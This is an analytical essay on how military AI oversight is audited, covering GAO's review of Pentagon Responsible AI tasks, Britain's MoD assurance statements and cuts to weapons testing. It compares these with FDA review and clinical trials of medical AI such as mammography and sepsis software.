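### Four measurements

An auditor of human oversight could start with the time spent on each decision, which a targeting system can log automatically. The average can be misleading. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 900 targets and 30 minutes on each of another 100, the average is three minutes and 18 seconds, although nine in ten targets received only 20 seconds. Any limit should therefore apply to the shortest reviews. For example, a rule could require a second person to examine any planned strike approved in under ten minutes.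 Because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, the log should also record which images and documents the reviewer opened.

The *rate of overruling* is the share of proposals that reviewers reject. The right rate depends on how often the software is wrong, since reviewers of excellent software should rarely reject anything. An auditor therefore needs an independent estimate of the software's errors to interpret it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers reject ten. Even if every rejection is justified, 90 mistakes have passed. An auditor can calculate this without judging individual cases. The auditor should also ask what happens to people who reject proposals, because a low rate may reflect pressure from superiors.

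*Planted errors* measure more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether screeners spot them. A targeting version would have to reliably block planted targets from reaching a weapon, and it would be safest to try it first in an exercise.

The planted cases also have to be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for objects missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test in which every second target is wrong would therefore make reviewers look much more alert than they are on an ordinary day.

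Lastly, an auditor can test the *ability to stop the system*, including the people who must stop it. A supervised weapon might display a target five seconds before firing. If the operator needs three seconds to recognise a mistake and one to press the stop button, and the command takes two seconds to arrive, it arrives a second after the weapon fires. Engineering tests of the button alone would not reveal this problem. The trial should therefore start when the mistake appears on the screen, with an operator who is not expecting it and a radio link as poor as it would be in combat.

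Decision-support software needs a different test, because an approved target may already be on a pilot's list by the time someone notices a mistake. During an exercise, an examiner could withdraw 50 approved targets at random and count how many crews received the cancellation before they were due to release their weapons.

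## What have checks on military principles found?

A Senate committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, checks how the department applies its AI principles by counting posts, meetings and finished tasks, and by asking ten officials about ten projects. The auditors did not time reviews or plant errors for operators to catch. Britain's defence ministry had published an account of its own progress a year earlier, and it too is mostly about offices, guidance and training.

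### From five principles to 64 tasks

After adopting its five principles in 2020, the Pentagon spent two years turning them into tasks it could assign. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six "tenets": governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. The department's 2022 implementation plan divided these into 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, and assigned the tasks to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides central guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies, which the Pentagon calls components, are responsible for carrying it out.

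Each step from principle to tenet to task made the duty easier to check but less directly about how the weapon behaves. The "reliable" principle concerns whether a system works safely within its defined uses. The tenet on warfighter trust calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, and many of the tasks are to develop the tools and processes that framework would need. Officials told GAO that one of the first tasks they finished was having components appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. An auditor can quickly confirm an appointment, but can't learn from it whether a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank.

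The tenets are also weaker than an order. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described their source as "a memo". She said that people who build AI for the Pentagon consider the tenets important, but that the tenets are not a department instruction.

### Ten officials, ten projects

GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered for one AI "use case", such as automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed. NPR and EconoTimes report these answers:

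| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Project requirements aligned with the tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in an operational environment | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

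EconoTimes reports that the four respondents in the top row had no requirements that matched the tenets. That is an omission and not necessarily a contradiction, although NPR's wording, that requirements for four projects weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", could suggest one. The omission matters because developers build to requirements and testers check against them. If nobody has written a requirement for, say, an off switch, a system without one can pass every test. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may have added requirements since.

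The three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs had not ruled it out. But they were answering for the projects, so it seems unlikely that anyone had a firm plan for monitoring.

The six officials who had identified a risk may have been running the more careful projects, since identifying risks is part of responsible development. It would be more worrying if the other four had looked for risks in systems close to deployment and found none. The count does not show how serious the six projects' risks were or whether anyone fixed them.

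GAO warned that its results do not generalise to the rest of the department. It examined ten AI use cases, which it did not choose at random, while the Pentagon had reported 378 by February 2026 and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even in a random sample of ten, finding a problem in four would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Officials were also describing their own projects to GAO, which did not test the software.

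The most useful findings may be the military services' complaints. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps said the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Pentagon presumably keeps many of its most sensitive systems there, so the tools were missing where a mistake could do great harm. The Air Force complained that the data, algorithms or other characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models were opaque.

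A buyer has the most power to fix that second problem before signing the contract. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* summarises an earlier audit of federal AI purchases. The audit found that officials at the federal disaster agency could not share some of a model's outputs with their partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A military tester who needs a supplier's training records could face the same difficulty.

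### Empty posts and missed targets

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The shortage was part of a much larger contraction. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, and auditors found that it had not assessed the effects, according to Noury (2026) in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

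The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO they had difficulties during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble learning about other components' practices, according to Bot Mutiny. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

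CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete in April 2026, EconoTimes reports. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) traced the department's schedule for these tasks to a management plan, which set targets of 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of September 2026. The Pentagon had finished 35 tasks, or about 55%, which was one short of the fiscal 2024 target 18 months after it fell due. To meet the September 2026 target, it would have had to finish another 19 in about five months.

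Those percentages give equal weight to appointing a Responsible AI lead and building a testing toolkit. Bureaucracy Times adds that the CDAO tracked whether offices had completed their tasks but had developed no metrics for Responsible AI itself. The department could therefore have finished all 64 tasks without knowing whether its systems had become more reliable.

The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) had already found in November 2024 that responsibilities were unclear. It reported that the CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI adoption strategy. The delay left other offices unsure of the CDAO's role and caused confusion between the CDAO and the department's chief information officer.

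On 14 August 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, the deputy secretary ordered the CDAO to report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts warned that this would sideline the office's work, but Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that having the department's innovation offices under one leader let the CDAO move much more quickly.

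GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and address its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but by 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR. The CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term across government. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office's website now listed only two officials and that spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. This would make it hard for an outsider to repeat the count of filled posts.

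### What Britain's senior officers sign

The British system, set out in the Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936, relies on annual statements from the organisations that use AI. The directive marks compulsory steps with "must" and recommended ones with "should". Its cover note calls it an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The policy does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does.

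The UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each of its 17 organisations, from the Army and Royal Navy to the mapmakers of the UK Hydrographic Office. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' first statements.

A Statement of AI Ethical Assurance must rest on "appropriate, auditable evidence". NOVA's *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (2026), a supplier's document that restates the rule, says that an organisation's executive board must provide one each year to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. In practice the senior officer submits it. That officer must ensure that the organisation has the processes, policies and routes for raising concerns needed to address each of the five British principles, so the statement is mainly an assurance about management.

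The UK Ministry of Defence says its senior officers do not develop, test or certify systems and are not responsible for "system-level assurance", the evidence that a particular product is fit for use. Other people in the organisation are supposed to produce that evidence. Burges Salmon, a law firm that advises suppliers, describes the officers as accountable for carrying out AI ethics and compliance work, but an officer could do all of that work properly without personally knowing a drone's error rate.

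Little of the evidence is public. The ministry published an 11-page summary with a few quotations, but not the 17 statements or the records behind them. The summary does not give the number of AI systems in use or name any system that failed a test. At the end, the ministry promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the summary has no section that sets them out. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of discussion cards on military AI ethics, notes that the ministry's ethical risk assessment toolkit is not available to the general public either.

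The summary gives a fairly frank account of shortages. Every statement described access to the right expertise as crucial, and the ministry calls the supply of qualified and experienced staff its most significant challenge. Just over half of the organisations, perhaps somewhat more, had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and a minority had not begun using AI. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, because without them less experienced buyers might duplicate work or fail to challenge a supplier.

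The ministry described its implementation as "at a formative stage" because it was still closing gaps in skills, data management and governance, and the officers had been doing the job for less than a year. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record an official describing the officers as "in the foothills" two months before the policy came out. Guidance on the evidence that teams should provide was still being prepared.

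The summary is less convincing in its reassuring conclusion that the organisations manage AI ethics differently but each in a way appropriate to the risks involved. An outsider would need to know the risks and the safeguards to agree, and the ministry published neither for any system.

### What each exercise checked

The American check was an audit by GAO, which is independent of the Pentagon, although the auditors relied heavily on what officials told them. The British check was a self-assessment.

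| | GAO, 2026 | UK senior officers' report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Named object** | Ten use cases and a 64-task plan | 17 organisations, but no particular systems |
| **Measured quantity** | Filled posts, finished tasks, survey answers | Rough shares, such as "over half" |
| **Failure threshold** | The Pentagon's own completion targets | None |
| **Procedure run by someone with access** | Interviews, records and a survey by outside auditors | Annual statements by the organisations themselves |
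| **Consequence** | Two recommendations, with no deadline | A promise of further work |

GAO's version is much easier to fail, and the Pentagon failed parts of it. But the table covers an organisation, and neither exercise produced a published measurement of how any AI system behaved. Even if all ten posts had been filled and the council had met every month, readers would still not know how often the target-recognition software was wrong.

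GAO examined guidance, implementation and oversight, as Congress had asked. Measuring a weapon's performance takes test ranges, trained crews and usually classified data, and a different part of the Pentagon is responsible for it.

### What operational testers measure

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees the realistic testing of major weapons. Testers give a new weapon to ordinary troops and see how well they can carry out a mission with it. The testers assess *effectiveness*, or whether the unit achieves its aim; *suitability*, which includes how often the equipment breaks and whether crews can run and repair it; and *survivability*, or how well it withstands attack, including cyber attack.

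The same approach can work for AI. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025), by a former soldier who works for the AI company Scale AI, gives the example of software watching a convoy of commercial pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and fighters use. Testers could show the software thousands of ambiguous convoys and record how often it confuses civilians with fighters.

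Testing more cases gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. Suppose the software wrongly flags 2 of 100 civilian trucks. The measured false positive rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7% (a 95% confidence interval). If it wrongly flags 40 of 2,000, the measured rate is still 2%, but the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%. A commander willing to accept a 3% rate could rely on the second test but not on the first. Testers would need to collect enough cases again for night, snow and a new country, which takes a lot of staff time.

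Proportionality is harder to test. Callahan suggests giving planning software a series of simulated strikes near schools or clinics. Testers would count how often it proposes a less harmful way to achieve the same aim, and how often it advises against a strike that would cause excessive harm. To score the second part, someone must first decide what counts as excessive, and lawyers may disagree. Testers would still be able to identify software that always recommended the largest bomb.

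Callahan also recommends red teaming, in which a separate group tries to fool the system into breaking the law of war, and repeating tests as the enemy and the software change. Scale AI sells AI evaluation and would benefit if the Pentagon took this advice, but the advice is sensible. The company has published some results from a joint project with CSIS that gave language models foreign-policy scenarios. The models were more likely to recommend that the United States or Britain escalate than that China, Russia or India do so.

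Accuracy figures for a targeting system occasionally become public too. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has changed since, and the figures don't include how often it mistook something else for a tank. But they are better evidence of Maven's reliability than a list of completed tasks, and publishing them did not obviously endanger anyone.

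### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors for support. He argued that the office duplicated work and that the cuts would save money. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports that, according to sources, the decision was at least partly triggered by the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield.

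A year later, GAO auditors found that the reductions had allowed weapons to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In fiscal year 2024 the office had received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual purchasing steps. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. The armed services can still test the others themselves, but the independent office does not check their plans and results.

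The public can also see less of the work that remains. DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website in 2026, and two Democratic lawmakers demanded an explanation in August, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The annual reports had been one of the few places where the public could learn which weapons had performed badly in tests.

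Testing policies are a problem as well as staffing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an audit that compared the Defense Department's testing policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies did not fully follow these practices, and the auditors made 13 recommendations. Repeated testing matters particularly for AI because a supplier may update a model many times, while a missile's design stays the same.

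The Pentagon set up its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. The centre was supposed to collect lessons from past strikes and help commanders apply them. Testers could use those lessons to decide which mistakes to look for, such as relying on an old file on a building that has since become a school. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close the centre and a related policy office. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it without new legislation, but it could cut the centre's staff.

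### Does the groundwork have to come first?

British officials can reasonably defend starting by setting up offices and training people. Assurance means gathering evidence and arranging it into an argument, and the UK Ministry of Defence does not yet have enough people who can do that. Test results are also of little use to an organisation that has no failure threshold, nobody accountable for responding to a failure and nobody monitoring the system after an update. GAO was therefore right to ask about requirements and monitoring, even though the answers were not measurements.

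This defence suits Britain in its first year better than the Pentagon in its sixth. It also justifies doing the groundwork before a system goes into service, but not using systems while the organisation gets ready. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017, three years before it adopted its principles, and American forces were using it in a war while 29 of the 64 tasks remained unfinished. The British ministry argues in its own summary that AI technologies "can no longer be treated as experimental". If that is right, the ministry should already have test results for the ones it uses.

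Hegseth would reject the defence for the opposite reason. In a January speech that NPR quotes, the defense secretary called the Pentagon's long staffing and committee cycles unacceptable and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". A council that goes months without meeting supports his complaint about committees. But the Pentagon has cut the staff who could find out how imperfect the systems are, which anyone comparing those two risks needs to know.

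Both governments may have good test results that they keep secret, so the lack of published measurements does not prove that nobody took any. They could usefully disclose how many AI systems are in service, how many have a written failure threshold, and how many an independent tester has checked against that threshold, all without describing a single weapon. GAO could verify those numbers in a classified setting and publish only the totals.

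## Why can medicine test more of its principles?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes a list of the devices it has authorised that have an AI component. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500, according to MedTech Dive. Most entries link to a summary of what the device is for and how its manufacturer tested it. The FDA had been reviewing devices for decades before AI arrived, so AI developers had to fit their products into an existing review system.

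### What medicine adds to a principle

The table shows what medical device review adds to a duty such as safety or accuracy, using the example of software that looks for breast cancer in screening mammograms.

| Addition | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | What is the device for, and who uses it on whom? | Helping radiologists read mammograms of women without symptoms |
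| **Reference standard** | How do testers know the right answer? | A biopsy, or two years without a cancer diagnosis |
| **Comparator** | Better or worse than what? | Two radiologists without the software |
| **Patient outcome** | Does the patient end up better off? | Fewer advanced cancers or deaths |
| **Approval before sale** | Who checks the evidence? | The FDA |
| **Incident reports** | What goes wrong in ordinary use? | Manufacturers must report serious problems |
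| **Recall** | What happens after a failure? | The manufacturer corrects or withdraws the device |

The comparator is especially useful because it gives hospitals a starting point for setting a failure threshold. The Pentagon's directive doesn't define "acceptable" failure, but a hospital can check whether radiologists make more mistakes with the software than without it.

### One device through American review

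Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores how likely each examination is to show cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it correctly classifies most of the cancers that radiologists find at screening and about half of those that appear between screenings. The FDA cleared the first version in late 2018.

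ScreenPoint intended its device to help radiologists read mammograms, not to replace them. It took the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 97% of 903 AI devices had taken this route. The route does not always require a clinical study, and the older device may never have had one either. A manufacturer can even base the comparison on a device that was voluntarily recalled.

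For software like Transpara, the usual evidence is a reader study. In a 2019 study by Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without the program, and their average AUC was 0.89 with it and 0.87 without it. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The improvement was small but real. But 100 of the 240 women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at an ordinary screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

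Harrison.ai backed a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions, and the FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one of the agency's reasons was that over several years it had put every application in one product category on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers had already brought a similar product to market. This is good evidence that outside review finds problems that experienced developers miss or leave in.

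The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Anyone who relies on human oversight as a safeguard faces the same difficulty, because a reviewer may have the time, training and authority to overrule a machine but still be unable to tell that it is wrong.

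Software also changes after its review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get permission for changes in advance. If the maker of a mammography program expects to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, the plan would describe that change, the test each new version must pass and the risks involved. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

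Few manufacturers have used this option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had authorised plans. The public documents for 72% of those plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the method for making and testing them, their likely effects and how users would be told about them.

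### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

Some medical software does not go through FDA review because a 2016 law excludes certain decision-support programs from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which ones. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for a program's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Under this law, human oversight therefore partly substitutes for official review.

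The new guidance makes that substitution easier. Software that offers a single recommendation used to fall outside the exclusion. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. The FDA also stopped treating support for time-critical decisions as a feature that makes software a device, according to National Law Review. The next day it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes.

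The change on time-critical decisions is the hardest to defend, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to check the reasons behind a recommendation. Software can still count as a device for other reasons, so the change's practical effect depends on the product.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence about Transpara comes from a Swedish trial that began in 2021, more than two years after the American clearance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read those with a low or intermediate score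 and two read those with a high score, with the program marking suspicious areas for them.

The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Doctors can't do a biopsy on every woman whose mammogram looks normal, but many missed cancers are diagnosed later, so counting them helps make up for the lack of a reference standard.

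The researchers also set the threshold for failure at a 20% increase: AI-supported screening would fail if the data could not rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

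| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Sensitivity** (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Screening found more cancers with about the same number of false alarms, so its positive predictive value rose from about 25% to 30%. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to an earlier analysis of the trial.

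But screening with AI found 76 more cancers and was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early might save lives. But some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these only as descriptive figures.

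The trial did not test whether fewer women died, which would take more years of follow-up and probably many more participants. It also tested only one program in one country, with one way of dividing the work. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the Swedish comparison doesn't apply directly.

The finding that AI improves screening without more false alarms comes from the use of Transpara in Sweden and can't be generalized to all mammography software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which another AI system read 115,973 past cases from five screening services by itself. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54. But it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader.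 That is about ten more women recalled per 1,000 for roughly two more cancers detected.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplied the program as part of its software, without FDA clearance. The researchers compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

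At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the program missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues also measured how much the program added to doctors' own judgment. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

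Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the program before using it. If so, a hospital could not learn from the company's own figures how well the program would work there. Outside tests of this version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version learns from each hospital's data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks much better than the Michigan study's result, but the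 two studies used different definitions and methods. The new version still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied a lot between institutions, so the 2026 study recommends that each hospital run its own test.

### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a commercial algorithm that American health systems were using to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. They obtained the medical records and algorithm scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and compared patients who had the same score.

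The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above a cutoff. At that cutoff, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. Someone who tested only the cost predictions would have found them well calibrated and might have called the algorithm fair. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with patients' health, which the programme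 was supposed to improve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company and demanded that it stop using any algorithm that discriminated.

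In both cases, outside researchers found the failure because a hospital had kept records of what the software predicted and what later happened to the patients, and shared those records with them. But both checks came after hospitals had adopted the software.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

A colonoscopy study raised the possibility that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, counts colonoscopy among the uses of AI with the strongest evidence of benefit from randomised trials.

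Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Before, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

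The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the earlier rate without it, which would be odd if doctors' dependence on the software were the only change.

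Still, the result matters to anyone who relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Before introducing targeting software, an army might run a trial with planted errors and find that its analysts notice most of them. If their skills then fade, they could do much worse a year later. The army would have to repeat the test, and probably have analysts do some of the work without the software to stay in practice.

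### How much evidence approved devices have

The Swedish trial is unusual. Windecker and colleagues found reports of a clinical study for 505 of the 903 devices on the FDA's list, or 56%. For another 24%, the documents stated that there had been no such study, and the rest did not specify. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised. 29% gave any information on results by sex and 23% by age, so a reader could not check basic fairness for most devices.

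*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. The researchers found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life as their main measure. Most of the others measured accuracy. The true numbers are probably higher, because they relied on links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial that a manufacturer had not listed there. Even if they missed nine out of ten trials, only about a quarter of the devices would have a registered trial.

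In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 FDA recalls. A recall does not always remove a device from use, since the manufacturer may be able to correct it with a software update or a new warning. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, which suggests that more testing before clearance could have caught some of the problems.

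It is less certain whether devices with clinical studies are safer. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they also found that devices combining software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), a difference Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

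A low recall rate can also mean that faults went unnoticed. If the software misses a tumour and the doctor then misses it too, the doctor may never learn of the mistake. American manufacturers must report serious incidents, but reporting is voluntary for most doctors. Ren and colleagues searched the American incident reports and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and found no match for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

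So medicine has better means of testing its principles, but it doesn't use them consistently. A hospital can run a trial to find out whether a mammography program works, but most manufacturers have been able to sell their devices without a trial.

### What transfers to weapons and frontier models

Armed forces could copy much of this for decision-support software. They could write down an intended use, such as finding artillery in open country, and require separate evidence for use in a city. They could also compare teams that use the software with teams that don't. In an exercise, an army could give 20 targeting teams the same 200 cases with known answers, let ten randomly chosen teams use the software, and count how many civilian sites each group approved for attack. As in Sweden, the army would decide beforehand how much worse the teams with the software could do before it failed the test.

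Change plans would suit military software too. A contract could specify which updates a supplier may make and which tests each new version must pass. The buyer could then accept an update without repeating the entire review or simply trusting the supplier.

The comparison works less well in combat. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but after an air strike there may be nobody left to identify the dead, and the force that fired may control the evidence. An enemy who learns what a targeting system looks for will also try to hide it or imitate something harmless, whereas tumours do not adapt to diagnostic software. Results from an earlier exercise could therefore become unreliable even if the software stayed the same.

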